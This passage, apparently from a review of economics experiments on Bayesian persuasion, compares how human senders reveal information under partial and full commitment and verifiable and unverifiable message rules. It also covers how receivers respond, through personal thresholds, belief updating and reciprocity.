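| Unverifiable | 1 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
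| Verifiable | 0.2 | 1 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Verifiable | 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| Verifiable | 1 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.25 | 0.69 |

Both measures move in the predicted directions. Under the unverifiable rule, φB rises with commitment from 0 to 0.34, about two thirds of the predicted rise. The whole increase comes between commitment levels of 0.2 and 0.8, as the theory predicts. Under the verifiable rule, φB falls from 0.90 to 0.77, only a quarter of the predicted fall. The last part of that fall, from 0.85 to 0.77, is fragile, with p-values ranging from 0.03 to 0.65 across four versions of the test.

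The theory fails most at full commitment. It predicts a φB of 0.50 under both rules, but the observed averages are 0.34 when the sender can lie and 0.77 when he can't. The gap appears at every percentile of the distribution, so it isn't due to a few odd senders. Fréchette and colleagues see a practical lesson here, because a rule against misreporting should in theory add nothing once the sender is fully committed, but in their experiment it more than doubled the information that senders conveyed.

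They describe the senders as revealing too little under the unverifiable rule and too much under the verifiable one. Whether senders revealed too little under the unverifiable rule depends on the measure, since the divergence at full commitment is 0.30, slightly above its predicted value of 0.25. When a signal has two messages that lead to different guesses, its divergence is the square of its correlation, so averages across very different senders can fall on opposite sides of their predicted values. For example, if three senders in ten told the whole truth and the other seven said nothing useful, both averages would be 0.30, which is above the predicted divergence but below the predicted correlation. The evidence that senders differed widely is therefore stronger than the evidence that they revealed too little. The gap between the rules does not depend on the choice of measure.

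The results at a commitment of 0.2 agree with older experiments on games without commitment, in which senders typically reveal more than theory predicts when information is unverifiable and less when it is verifiable. At 0.8 and above, senders instead reveal more than predicted under the verifiable rule and, when φB is the measure, less than predicted under the unverifiable rule.

### The same sender before and after he sees the ball

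Comparisons between treatments involve different people, but the revision stage also allows a comparison of each sender with himself. At a commitment of 0.8, theory predicts exactly how his behavior should change.

Under the unverifiable rule, φB fell from 0.43 for the announced signals to 0.02 for the revisions. Senders with a red ball changed almost nothing, while senders with a blue ball replaced the blue message with the red one, breaking a promise to tell the truth once it was in their interest to do so. Under the verifiable rule, φB rose from 0.83 to 0.99. Senders with a red ball switched from silence to showing the ball, and senders with a blue ball switched from the blue message to silence. φB therefore moved in opposite directions under the two rules, as predicted, which a general tendency to become more secretive or more honest after seeing the ball could not explain.

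The revisions come very close to the theoretical values of 0 and 1, but the announced signals are not close to theirs. At a commitment of 0.8, the announced signal by itself should have a φB of 0.60 under the unverifiable rule and 0.71 under the verifiable rule, but the observed averages were 0.43 and 0.83. So most of the error arises before the sender sees the ball. Senders' strategies also varied more in the announced signals than in the revisions, with variances of 0.43 and 0.28 under the unverifiable rule and 0.45 and 0.23 under the verifiable rule. One reason may be that announcing a signal is harder, since the sender has to choose probabilities for two balls he has not seen, whereas in the revision he only has to decide what to say about the ball in front of him.

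At a commitment of 0.2 the pattern is similar, with φB falling from 0.48 to 0.00 under the unverifiable rule and rising from 0.88 to 0.94 under the verifiable one. Theory gives less guidance here, because the receiver should largely disregard the announcement, so the sender can announce almost anything. The revisions at 0.2 are the closest the data come to a game without commitment. Under the unverifiable rule, senders sent the red message for 89 per cent of red balls and 64 per cent of blue ones. They admitted to a blue ball 24 per cent of the time, although nobody would have seen them revise. Even so, a receiver who relied on those red messages would have been right only 41 per cent of the time. Under the verifiable rule, senders showed 92 per cent of red balls and sent no message for 72 per cent of blue ones.

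A sender revised only the part of his signal that applied to the ball he had seen, so the experimenters never observed how he would have revised the part for the other colour. They used the average revision in his session instead. This substitution affects the figures for partial commitment but not those for full commitment, where the gap between the rules is the main puzzle.

### Commitment blindness

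Fréchette and colleagues attribute the gap to some senders choosing a signal as if they could still change it after seeing the ball. They call this habit commitment blindness, and Wu and Ye's menu would have hidden it.

Under the unverifiable rule, a sender who ignores his commitment power sends the red message for every ball, so the receiver learns nothing and the sender earns nothing if the receiver is Bayesian. Under the verifiable rule, the same sender shows every red ball and sends no message for blue ones, so the receiver learns everything. Ignoring commitment therefore makes messages less informative under the unverifiable rule and more informative under the verifiable rule, which is the pattern at full commitment.

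To identify commitment-blind senders, the experimenters needed to see the same person with and without commitment, so they looked at the two treatments with a commitment of 0.8. Such a sender should use the same strategy in both stages, the one that theory predicts for the revision. They used k-means, a clustering algorithm that sorts observations into a chosen number of groups so that the members of each group lie as close as possible to its centre. Each observation consisted of the eight probabilities of sending the red and blue messages for each colour of ball in each stage. They asked for four groups under each rule.

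| Group | Unverifiable rule: share | φB | Verifiable rule: share | φB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to equilibrium | 46% | 0.51 | 23% | 0.57 |
| Commitment-blind | 30% | 0.01 | 33% | 0.94 |
| Mostly truthful in both stages | 9% | 0.64 | 22% | 0.93 |
| Revises as predicted, but conceals too little in the announcement | – | – | 22% | 0.89 |
| No clear pattern | 15% | 0.20 | – | – |

The shares are of observed strategies, not people, but a typical sender stayed in the same group more than 80 per cent of the time, so the groups come close to describing types of sender. The sorting is also fairly clear-cut. In every group, at least three quarters of the strategies had a probability above 90 per cent of belonging there, as estimated by Fréchette and colleagues.

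Weighting each group's φB by its share gives averages of 0.32 under the unverifiable rule and 0.84 under the verifiable rule, almost exactly those observed. Commitment blindness can explain most of the gap between the observed and predicted averages under the unverifiable rule, but less than half of it under the verifiable rule. If the blind senders had behaved like the group close to equilibrium, the average would have risen to about 0.47 under the unverifiable rule, where the prediction is 0.50, and fallen to 0.72 under the verifiable rule, where it is 0.57. The rest of the excess under the verifiable rule comes from the two other groups, which together make up 44 per cent of strategies and reveal nearly as much as the blind senders do.

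Members of one of those two groups understood that they could renege, and did so in the revision, but their announcements still gave away almost everything. Under the verifiable rule, a successful sender has to promise silence about a red ball, even though revealing it is certain to win him the guess. A person may understand commitment and still not think of this strategy. Commitment blindness accounts well for the missing information under the unverifiable rule, but it is one of at least two reasons senders reveal too much under the verifiable rule.

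Fréchette and colleagues are cautious about what causes the habit, because their design cannot separate three possible explanations. Some senders may misunderstand what it means for the announced signal to bind them. Others may understand it but hold wrong beliefs about receivers, for instance that most will trust a red message. A sender may also work backwards, deciding what to say after seeing the ball and copying that into the announcement. The overwhelming majority of strategies that hardly changed between the two stages were commitment-blind, but this would be true under any of the three explanations.

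Against Bayesian receivers, this habit costs a blind sender who can lie $1.33 a round at full commitment, or $33 over 25 rounds. It also persists, since the groups are based on the last ten rounds, after senders had seen the outcomes of at least 15 rounds.

### Explanations that the experimenters set aside

The receivers in this experiment were not perfect Bayesians. φB leaves out their mistakes, but senders may have been responding sensibly to them. Fréchette and colleagues calculated that senders' best replies to the receivers' actual behaviour would produce only about 35 per cent of the gap between the rules. Those replies would also raise informativeness under the unverifiable rule, where the observed average is below the prediction.

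Lying aversion, a dislike of saying false things even when it pays, is the most familiar explanation for excessive honesty in laboratory games. A lying-averse sender who is able to lie would announce a highly informative signal, which would push φB above 0.50 at full commitment, but the observed value is only 0.34. Under the unverifiable rule, the mostly truthful group, whose behaviour fits a mild aversion to lying, accounts for only 9 per cent of strategies.

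This argument works against lying aversion as the only cause of the gap, but less well against it as one of several causes. The corresponding group makes up 22 per cent of strategies under the verifiable rule, where it adds to the excess of information. Honesty could explain part of that excess, and confusion could explain the shortfall under the other rule. Commitment blindness is the simpler account because it explains both the excess and the shortfall with one habit, but the group shares suggest that there was more than one cause.

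Level-k models start from a naive level-0 player who follows a simple strategy, and add more sophisticated players who each expect the others to reason one step less than they do. Such models have done well in games where players must guess each other's strategies. Here the receiver sees the announced signal and the message, so at full commitment she has nothing to guess about the sender. Further steps of reasoning therefore matter little, and the predictions depend almost wholly on how a level-0 sender behaves. Informativeness goes up under both rules if he tells the truth and down under both if he always sends the same message, so neither assumption raises it under one rule and lowers it under the other.

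Fairness does not explain the senders' behavior either. A blind sender under the unverifiable rule earns nothing from a Bayesian receiver, who makes $1.33 by guessing blue. Switching to the best reply to actual receivers would raise both players' earnings, so a sender who cared about the receiver, or about the gap between their earnings, would also want to switch. A wish for equal payoffs also doesn't explain why senders are so open under the verifiable rule. The sender-optimal signal pays both players equally, whereas full disclosure pays the receiver three times as much as the sender, so a sender would have to be generous to prefer it. Fréchette and colleagues leave open the possibility that more complex social motives play some part.

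They also fitted a quantal response equilibrium, a model in which players make errors but choose better options more often. The model reproduced 70 to 80 per cent of the gap when it included the four typical strategies of each treatment.

### A simpler game and a harder receiver

Some of the departures may arise because announcing a signal is complicated. Fréchette and colleagues ran two more treatments that bear on this, both with full commitment under the unverifiable rule.

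In the first, with 70 participants, Fréchette and colleagues removed the option of sending no message. That option is redundant when the sender can lie, and senders in the main treatments used it only about 10 per cent of the time. With two messages, φB rose significantly, from 0.34 to 0.41, but remained significantly below 0.50. The share of strategies with no clear pattern fell from 21 to 13 per cent, and the share in the groups that come close to a best reply to actual receivers rose from 44 to 63.5 per cent. Fréchette and colleagues conclude that the extra message adds noise without changing typical behaviour much. But removing it closed more than two fifths of the 0.16 gap between φB and 0.50, so at least part of the apparent undercommunication was probably confusion about the screen.

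The second treatment, with 72 participants, kept the three messages but made the receiver harder to persuade. As in the variant described in the first section, a smaller prize for a correct guess of red raises the persuasion threshold q from 1/2 to 3/4, so the sender should lie about fewer blue balls. The sender's task is as complicated as before, so if senders were merely confused by the sliders, their signals should not become more informative.

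φB cannot compare the two treatments, because a posterior of 0.74 would lead a Bayesian to guess red in the main game and blue in this one. The posterior divergence can, and it rose from 0.30 to 0.42. Theory predicted a rise from 0.25 to 0.63, so senders responded in the right direction and made about a third of the predicted adjustment.

Many senders in this treatment came close to the new optimum. A smaller group announced roughly the signal that would have been best in the main game, which isn't informative enough to persuade a receiver with the higher threshold. Another group was commitment-blind. These senders always say red, so they have no reason to react to the threshold. The sender's prize was also higher in this treatment, which might make senders more careful, but the design doesn't separate this effect from that of the threshold.

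### Costly verification and selective disclosure

Under the verifiable rule in the urn game, the software blocks all false messages, so receivers never have to check a claim. Outside the laboratory, checking a claim usually takes time, effort or money. *Costly verification and commitment in persuasion* (Zhou, 2023) combined costly verification with partial commitment, in theory and in an experiment. Making verification easier significantly improved the transmission of information when commitment was low but had only a limited effect when it was high.

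That agrees with the theory of the urn game, in which rules against lying matter less as commitment grows. In the urn data, the difference in φB between the two rules does shrink, from 0.90 at a commitment of 0.2 to 0.53 at 0.8, but it is still 0.43 at full commitment, where the theory predicts no difference. The results do not contradict each other, though, because making a check cheaper is a weaker intervention than banning false messages, and the two games differ in other ways.

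The experiments differ more over which player departs from the theory. Zhou found that senders generally anticipated receivers' behaviour and responded well to it, while receivers responded too little to commitment. The receivers' behaviour was consistent with base-rate neglect (giving the prior too little weight) and conservatism (revising beliefs too little in response to evidence). In the urn game, Fréchette and colleagues attribute most of the gap between the rules to senders.

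Both experiments treat weak commitment as a loss for the sender, because he can go back on his word after learning the state. Recent theory shows that the loss depends on how he learns the state. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, the sender never observes the state directly, but runs tests and chooses which results to disclose. Circumstances limit how many tests he can run, and he cannot forge results. The receiver doesn't know how many tests he ran or what the hidden ones found. There is still an equilibrium in which the sender earns exactly what he would under full commitment.

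The result requires two conditions. The sender must always be able to run at least one test, and the receiver must have some reasonable action, or random mixture of actions, that the sender never prefers to the actions his optimal signal would lead to. The threat of this response keeps the sender from showing anything unexpected. The second condition holds whenever the sender wants the same action in every state, as he does in the urn game.

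In the main example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and a receiver buys it only if the probability that it is good is at least 3/4. With commitment, the seller would use a test that every good product and a third of bad ones pass. Without commitment, suppose the seller can hide failed tests and has a 50 per cent chance after each test of being able to run another. He then uses a stricter test, which every good product but only a fifth of bad ones pass, repeats it as often as he can, and shows a single pass. If the receiver knew the test had been run only once, a pass would raise the probability that the product is good to 83 per cent. Because the seller may be hiding failures, the receiver puts it at 75 per cent, which is just enough to buy. Over all attempts, a third of bad products get a pass, the same share as with commitment.

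In the urn game, the sender does worse without commitment because he learns the colour of the ball at the revision stage. The seller in the example has only test results, which the receiver can discount in advance.

*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) shows a further limit to this result. The sender publicly commits to one test, then can run more in private and choose which outcomes to disclose. He cannot reach the commitment payoff in any equilibrium if the receiver is uncertain enough about how many extra tests the sender can run, and if the sender could gain from selective disclosure after running the test that is optimal under full commitment. Otherwise there can be equilibria in which he does.

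## How receivers respond to the signals they see

The sender-optimal signal gives the sender the predicted payoff only if the receiver is Bayesian. Such a receiver would never guess red when her posterior is below the persuasion threshold q, and would always guess red when it is at or above q.

Taken together, receivers seldom guess red when its posterior probability is low, guess it more often as that probability rises, and sometimes guess blue even when red is almost certain. A sender can therefore gain by making a message more convincing than a Bayesian receiver would need, and a message that falls slightly short will still persuade some receivers.

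### How often receivers guess as predicted

Nguyen's receivers, who could count cards instead of applying Bayes' rule, made the predicted guess in 91 per cent of rounds, a rate that hardly changed between sessions or over time. Wu and Ye's receivers had to work out the odds themselves, but they faced only five situations. The table gives the posterior in each and the share of guesses that matched a Bayesian's.

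| Detector | Message | Posterior on red | Bayesian guess | Share of guesses that matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | blue | 0 | blue | 98% |
| Full | red | 1 | red | 96% |
| Partial | blue | 0 | blue | 98% |
| Partial | red | 0.68 | red | 86% |
| None | no message | 0.30 | blue | 88% |

In the last ten rounds, receivers followed conclusive messages at least 99 per cent of the time, so their early mistakes disappeared with practice. Their response to the noisy red message did not improve, and 83 per cent followed it in those rounds. The two uncertain cases in the table are about equally far from the threshold, on opposite sides. A wrong guess costs 18 cents on average in one and 20 cents in the other, and receivers guessed wrong about equally often in both.

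Receivers did much worse in Fréchette and colleagues' treatment with full commitment and two messages, in which senders could lie and set any probabilities they liked. Over the last ten rounds, receivers guessed red 57 per cent of the time when the posterior probability of red was above one half and 11 per cent of the time when it was below. Bayesian receivers would always have guessed red in the first case and never in the second. Some receivers guessed blue at least occasionally when the posterior was close to 1.

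The colour of the message also affected receivers' guesses, whatever posterior the message implied. When the posterior was above one half, receivers guessed red 62 per cent of the time after a red message and 38 per cent after a blue one. When it was below one half, they guessed red 21 per cent of the time after a red message and 5 per cent after a blue one. A Bayesian's guess depends only on the posterior, so neither gap should exist. The size of the gaps is harder to interpret, because each comparison covers a range of posteriors. Below one half, for instance, blue messages probably carried lower posteriors than red ones, so receivers who respond gradually to evidence would guess red less often after blue messages even if they ignored the colour.

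A blue message can make red likely if the sender uses the colours backwards or sends the blue message for many red balls. The overall rate of 57 per cent implies that about a fifth of the posteriors above one half came with a blue message, and a receiver who takes such a message literally will misjudge which colour is likely. Silence does not seem to mislead receivers in this way. In Fréchette and colleagues' main treatments with full commitment, receivers responded to silence under the verifiable rule much as they responded to the red message under the unverifiable rule, once the comparison accounted for the posterior. The redundant third message did not confuse receivers either, since they responded to the red message in about the same way with or without it.

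Part of the contrast between the experiments comes from how each one measures agreement with the theory. About 62 per cent of the messages in Wu and Ye's experiment made the colour certain. Weighting the five rates in the table by how often each situation arose gives an overall match of about 93 per cent, close to Nguyen's 91. But a receiver who always guessed blue would have matched the theory in 63 per cent of rounds.

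In the two-message treatment, the two posteriors that a signal produces must average to one third, so at least one is below one half, and at least half of the receivers' guesses concerned such a posterior. Receivers guessed red 57 per cent of the time when the posterior was above one half and 11 per cent of the time when it was below, so their guesses matched the theory at least 73 per cent of the time, still well short of 93 per cent.

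Some of the remaining difference comes from how close the posteriors were to the threshold of one half. Every posterior on Wu and Ye's menu was at least 0.18 away from it, whereas a sender with sliders can choose any posterior and in theory should choose exactly one half. But nearly three in ten signals in the two-message treatment belonged to a group with an average φB of 0.82, so receivers saw many red messages that were easy to believe.

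Fréchette and colleagues' receivers also had less help in judging messages. Nguyen's receivers could see the cards. Wu and Ye's had no such aid, but they met the same noisy red message about nine times in 30 rounds and learned each time whether the ball was red. They could therefore discover that the message was right about two times in three without knowing Bayes' rule. In the two-message treatment, receivers met a new sender with new probabilities in every round, so they had to redo the calculation each time. The size of the payment cannot explain the gap, because guessing blue at a posterior of 0.68 would have cost Fréchette and colleagues' receivers 72 cents on average, four times what it cost Wu and Ye's.

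Receivers lose more information by departing from Bayesian guessing when messages are noisy. With full commitment and the verifiable rule, senders' signals had a φB of 0.77, and receivers achieved a correlation φ of 0.68. When senders could lie, φB was 0.34 and φ was 0.22, a loss of more than a third. These figures may understate the loss, because a receiver who guesses red at a posterior of 0.49 and blue otherwise can have a positive φ when φB is zero.

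### Personal thresholds

A rate of 57 per cent could mean that every receiver follows persuasive messages some of the time, or that some receivers almost always follow them and others almost never do. To find out which, Fréchette and colleagues looked for a threshold for each receiver, a posterior at or above which she guesses red and below which she guesses blue. A Bayesian's threshold is one half. A sceptic's is higher because she wants more evidence than a Bayesian does, and a gullible receiver's is lower.

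Each receiver in the two-message treatment made 20 guesses over the last ten rounds, one for each message in each round. For each receiver, the experimenters chose the threshold that matched the most guesses. Usually a range of thresholds fit equally well, so they used the midpoint. If a receiver guessed red at 0.7 and blue at 0.4, for example, they set the threshold at 0.55. Even a perfect Bayesian could be assigned a threshold of 0.55 this way, so they compared each receiver with a hypothetical Bayesian who had seen the same messages.

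A single threshold explained every guess for 46 per cent of receivers, and more than four in five guesses for 89 per cent. About a quarter of receivers had a threshold within five percentage points of a Bayesian receiver's, and a third were within ten points. The rest were spread on both sides, some sceptical and some gullible.

The test behind the 89 per cent figure is lenient. A receiver who guessed blue 17 times out of 20 would pass it with a threshold above every posterior she saw, whichever three messages she believed. The 46 per cent figure is better evidence, since a single guess inconsistent with her threshold would disqualify a receiver. In the main treatments, where each receiver made 30 guesses, 55 per cent of receivers never departed from their threshold under the verifiable rule, compared with 24 per cent under the unverifiable one. Here too the verifiable rule made consistency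 easier, because more of its messages were conclusive.

When receivers have different thresholds, their average response rises gradually with the posterior, even though each receiver switches only once from blue to red. At any posterior, the share of red guesses equals the share of receivers whose threshold is at or below that posterior. Suppose ten receivers have thresholds of 0.35, 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80. Nobody guesses red at a posterior of 0.3, two do at 0.4, five at 0.5, eight at 0.6 and all ten at 0.8.

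Fréchette and colleagues attribute only part of the slope they observed to this mixture of thresholds. More than half of the receivers in the two-message treatment made at least one guess inconsistent with their own threshold, and these errors flatten the curve further.

A slope could also come from probability matching, which means guessing red 60 per cent of the time when red has a 60 per cent chance. Across the treatments, a threshold rule predicted the guesses of about 83 per cent of receivers more accurately than probability matching did. The comparison slightly favoured the threshold rule, because the experimenters fitted a threshold to each receiver's own guesses, whereas probability matching has nothing to fit. Still, few receivers seem to have been matching probabilities.

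### What receivers believe

Guesses alone cannot show why a receiver has a threshold of 0.6. She may have calculated the posterior correctly but want a margin of safety. She may have miscalculated it, so that a Bayesian posterior of 0.6 seems to her like an even chance. Or she may be guessing blue to punish a sender who has told her little.

Tang and Ho (2021), in *On the Bayesian Rational Assumption in Information Design*, tested how people respond to signals when there is no sender. They recruited 400 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. A computer picked one of two urns, X or Y, and drew a ball from it. The workers knew how likely each urn was and what mixture of red and blue balls each contained. They saw the ball's colour, guessed the urn, and earned three cents if they were right. The urn corresponds to the state and the mixtures to the signal, but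 nobody gained from a guess of X.

Tang and Ho chose the urns' contents so that the posterior probability of urn X after a red ball ranged from 0.2 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. The share of workers who chose X rose with the posterior in an S-shape, without a jump at 0.5. This gradual rise therefore appears even when receivers have no persuader to distrust. Some of it may be due to carelessness, given the stakes, and Tang and Ho allowed for workers who guessed at random.

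The workers also departed from Bayes' rule in a way that random guessing does not explain. The prior probability of urn X was 0.4 for half of them and 0.2 for the other half, and the urns' contents differed so that both halves faced the same posteriors. To give a posterior of 0.5, for instance, urn X held only red balls in both halves, while urn Y was 67 per cent red in the first and 25 per cent red in the second. Bayesians would have guessed the same way in both halves, but the two groups guessed differently at the same posteriors, so they must have given the prior and the evidence the wrong relative weights.

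More recent experiments measure those proportions by asking receivers what they believe. In *Online Appendix for Disentangling Probabilistic and Strategic Errors*, Geng and Guan report on a persuasion game in which a receiver accepts or rejects. Rejecting pays her 10 units, and accepting pays 15 in one state and 6 in the other, so she should accept if the good state has a probability of at least 4/9. The persuader, who benefits when she accepts, chooses between a more accurate and a less accurate test of the state. The receiver states her belief before she learns which test he chose, after she learns it, and after she sees the result.

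In this game, unlike the urn game with full commitment, the receiver can learn about the state from the persuader's choice of test. In some sessions he knows the state when he chooses, and in others he has set the probability of the good state himself, between 0.2 and 0.6. A persuader who knows the state is bad, or who has set a low probability of the good state, prefers the less accurate test, and a receiver who understands this becomes suspicious when he chooses it.

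Geng and Guan estimated how much weight receivers gave to their prior belief and to the result. A Bayesian gives each a weight of 1. (The weights are exponents that the receiver in effect applies to the odds before multiplying them.) Across four versions of the game, the weight on the prior belief ranged from 0.17 to 0.47, and the weight on the result from 0.60 to 0.88. Receivers underused both, and neglected the prior belief more. Zhou's experiment on costly verification suggests the same two errors, though he inferred them from receivers' behaviour.

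The two errors can make a receiver easier or harder to persuade, depending on their direction. In the urn game, the prior odds on red are one to two, and a red message from the sender-optimal signal doubles them to even. A receiver who gave the prior a weight of 0.4 and the message a weight of 0.7 would put the probability of red at about 55 per cent, and would be too easy to persuade. Errors of this size could explain the gullible receivers in Fréchette and colleagues' experiment, but not the sceptics, who must have made different mistakes or had other reasons to guess blue.

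Receivers also learned too little from the persuader's choice of test. In equilibrium, a receiver who sees that the persuader chose the less accurate test should believe, before seeing the result, that the probability of the good state is no more than about 0.26, and 0.2 in some versions. The average belief receivers stated at that stage was at least 0.34 in every version. For 64 to 86 per cent of receivers, depending on the version, this failure to reason about the persuader moved the final belief further from equilibrium than faulty updating did.

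Receivers' errors in updating seem to be separate from their errors in reasoning about the persuader. Guan (2024), in *The Errors behind Being Persuaded*, reports that the two were similar in size and largely unrelated across people. In Geng and Guan's data, receivers who had taken a course in probability or statistics made smaller updating errors, but those who had taken a course in game theory did not reason significantly better about the persuader.

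Receivers acted on their beliefs, at least as a group. Geng and Guan compared how often receivers accepted in each situation with how often their stated beliefs implied they should. The situations ranked similarly on both measures, with a rank correlation of 0.78, where 1 means identical order. This suggests that much of receivers' error arises when they form beliefs, before they choose an action.

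### Trust in an announcement that may not bind

With partial commitment, the receiver must judge how much to rely on an announcement that the sender may have revised. Fréchette and colleagues tested this with what they call the interim posterior, the belief a Bayesian would hold if she took the announcement as final. At full commitment, this is the true posterior, but at a commitment of 0.2 a sensible receiver should give it little weight.

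Receivers generally trusted a convincing announcement far more when they knew that it bound the sender. Under the unverifiable rule with full commitment, they guessed red 40 percentage points more often when the red message had an interim posterior above one half than when it had one below. At a commitment level of 0.2, the difference was only 6 points. Under the verifiable rule, where silence is the message that is harder to interpret, the corresponding differences were 56 and 14 points.

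Trust in the message is separate from trust in the announcement. At a commitment of 0.2 under the unverifiable rule, every receiver whose threshold differed from a Bayesian's was gullible. Receivers also believed too much in older experiments on cheap talk, but here the result is partly automatic. If the sender revises as the theory predicts, the probability of red after a red message is at most 38 per cent, however honest his announcement. When almost no message justifies a guess of red, a sceptic and a Bayesian both guess blue every time, so the experiment cannot distinguish them by their guesses.

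### The signal that pays best against real receivers

A sender who wants to earn as much as possible should choose the signal that suits the receivers he will actually meet. If he always sends the red message for a red ball, the message appears with probability m/p, where m is the prior and p the posterior it creates. Let S(p) be the share of receivers who guess red at that posterior. Leaving aside the few who guess red after a blue message, he succeeds with probability

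m × S(p) / p.

Raising p, the probability a Bayesian would assign to the sender's preferred state after seeing the message, makes the message more convincing but rarer. Bayesian receivers always choose the action the sender wants once p reaches the threshold of one half. S(p), the share of receivers who choose that action, is therefore already 1 at the threshold, and raising p further only makes the message rarer. If S(p) is still rising at one half, a more convincing message can persuade enough additional receivers to make up for being sent less often.

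The table illustrates the effect with ten hypothetical receivers whose thresholds range from 0.35 to 0.80. It gives the sender's expected payoff in the urn game, where m is 1/3 and the prize is $2.

| Posterior after a red message | Chance of a red message | Receivers who guess red | Sender's payoff | Payoff against Bayesians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 83% | 2 in 10 | $0.33 | $0 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 5 in 10 | $0.67 | $1.33 |
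| 0.6 | 56% | 8 in 10 | $0.89 | $1.11 |
| 0.7 | 48% | 9 in 10 | $0.86 | $0.95 |
| 0.8 | 42% | 10 in 10 | $0.83 | $0.83 |
| 1 (full information) | 33% | 10 in 10 | $0.67 | $0.67 |

This sender earns no more from the textbook optimum than from full disclosure. His best choice is a posterior of 0.6, and choosing 0.8 instead costs him only six cents.

Fréchette and colleagues did the same calculation with real receivers. They estimated how the chance of a red guess depended on the message and its posterior, then worked out what a sender would earn from a range of signals between no information and full information. In both treatments with full commitment, the payoff rose and then fell as the signal became more informative, and it was higher with full information than with none, as the theory predicts. But the curve was flatter than predicted and peaked at a more informative signal.

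When senders could lie, the sender's best reply had a φB of 0.60, against 0.50 in theory. At 0.60, the sender sends the red message for about 37 per cent of blue balls instead of half of them, which raises the posterior after a red message to 0.57. Under the verifiable rule, the best reply had a φB of 0.75. The sender then stays silent about roughly one blue ball in five, and the posterior after silence is 0.71. Tang and Ho found a similar shift in their online task. They measured a signal's persuasiveness by multiplying the chance of drawing a red ball by the share of workers who chose urn X after seeing one. By this measure, the most persuasive signal in the group with the higher prior gave a posterior between 0.6 and 0.7, and the group with the lower prior showed a similar pattern.

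The exact position of the peak is less certain than its direction. Fréchette and colleagues' two estimates, 0.60 and 0.75, are far apart, although receivers responded in similar ways under the two rules. When the curve is flat, small differences in behaviour can move the peak a long way while hardly changing what the sender earns. The flatness also makes it harder for a sender to learn from his own results, since a signal that is somewhat too honest or too bold lowers his earnings only a little in most rounds.

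## Reciprocity, and persuasion compared with payment

A receiver who guesses blue after a convincing red message may have miscalculated, or she may be refusing on purpose. The sender-optimal signal leaves her no better off than she would be without information, so she can deny the sender his prize without lowering her own expected earnings. She might do this if she thinks he has kept too much. Economists call this motive reciprocity, the wish to reward kindness and punish unkindness.

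### The price of a refusal

Suppose the receiver earns the same prize for a correct guess of either colour. If her posterior on red is p after a red message, she wins the prize with probability p if she follows the message and 1 − p if she refuses. Refusing therefore lowers her expected winnings by 2p − 1 of the prize, which is nothing at a posterior of 1/2 and the whole prize at a posterior of 1.

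In the experiment by Wu and Ye, the noisy red message gives a posterior of 0.68, so refusing it costs the receiver 18 units on average, or 36 per cent of her 50-unit prize, and costs the sender all of his 100 units. Refusing is therefore a cheap way to punish him, since he loses more than five units for each one she gives up.

The receiver's position resembles the responder's in the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts the split or leaves both with nothing. Responders often reject small offers, although rejecting costs them money. In the urn game with one red ball and two blue, the receiver gets none of the joint gain from information under the sender-optimal signal and half of it under full information.

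### Senders who seem unkind

In *Bayesian Persuasion and Reciprocity*, Au and Li (2018) added reciprocity to the persuasion model and tested it in the laboratory. According to Fréchette and colleagues, senders chose the posteriors directly instead of setting the probability of each message, so receivers did not have to apply Bayes' rule. Miscalculating the posterior therefore could not explain why a receiver refused a persuasive message.

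Receivers still responded less to the information than the standard model predicts. According to Wu and Ye's summary, Au and Li attribute this to reciprocity, arguing that receivers see a sender who provides too little information as unkind and punish him by disregarding his suggestions. This explanation is more plausible here than in the urn experiment because the design rules out one of its main rivals. Receivers may still have been careless, or unwilling to bet on odds of six to four.

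Other work supports the idea that people treat communication as something to reward or punish. *Communication as Gift-Exchange* (2019), a theoretical paper on cheap talk, treats information as a gift that the recipient often cannot verify. In a persuasion experiment, the recipient can verify it because the software shows her the signal. *Deception and reciprocity* reports an experiment in which people lied more often the less they had received in an earlier stage. Participants seemed to have moral qualms about lying for their own gain, but not about lying out of spite.

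Battigalli (2025), in *Reciprocity*, defines one player's kindness to another as the payoff he expects to give her minus an equitable payoff, so he is unkind if the difference is negative. Theorists commonly take the equitable payoff to be halfway between the most and the least he could have given her. In the urn game, the receiver earns $2.00 under full information and $1.33 under the sender-optimal signal, so the equitable payoff is $1.67. A sender who chooses the sender-optimal signal is 33 cents unkind. One who sends the red message for a quarter of the blue balls is neither kind nor unkind.

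In the version of the theory that Battigalli (2020) gives for negative reciprocity, the receiver cares about her own earnings and also about repaying unkindness. Her utility is

u = π + θ · min(κS, 0) · κR,

where π is her own payoff, κS is the sender's kindness to her, κR is her kindness to him, and θ measures how much she cares about paying him back. If he has been kind, the second term is zero and only money matters. If he has been unkind, she gains from being unkind in return.

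After a red message, a guess of red gives the sender $2 and a guess of blue gives him nothing. The halfway point is $1, so κR is 1 for red and −1 for blue. If the sender has been unkind by k dollars, she compares 2p − θk from guessing red with 2(1 − p) + θk from guessing blue, and guesses red only if

p ≥ 1/2 + θk/2.

Her threshold now depends on how the sender has treated her. At the sender-optimal signal k is 0.33, so any positive θ makes her refuse. The tiny concession that persuades an indifferent receiver may not be enough for her. With θ = 1, the sender can send the red message for at most 37 per cent of blue balls and still persuade her, which gives a posterior of 0.58. He then earns $1.15 instead of $1.33.

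This is almost exactly the signal that would have earned the most from the real receivers in Fréchette and colleagues' experiment. The match is partly luck, since θ = 1 is only a convenient choice. But it shows that we cannot infer from the highest-earning signal whether receivers are resentful or only prone to error, because both kinds of receiver give a sender reason to be more truthful.

### Resentment or error

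Mistakes that help the sender can distinguish carelessness from resentment, because a careless receiver errs in both directions, while a resentful one guesses blue too often.

Receivers in Wu and Ye's experiment made mistakes that helped the sender and mistakes that hurt the sender. They guessed red after the None detector, which rewarded a sender who had told them nothing, about as often as they failed to guess red after the noisy red message, and the two mistakes cost them about the same. An error rate that depends only on the cost of the error can explain both mistakes without assuming that receivers resented the sender, and Wu and Ye explain their data with a model of such errors.

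Reciprocity may still explain some of their data. Senders rarely chose None later on, so many of the mistakes after it probably came from inexperienced receivers. Refusals of the noisy red message, however, did not become less frequent with practice. Either lasting resentment or lasting difficulty with two-to-one odds would produce this pattern.

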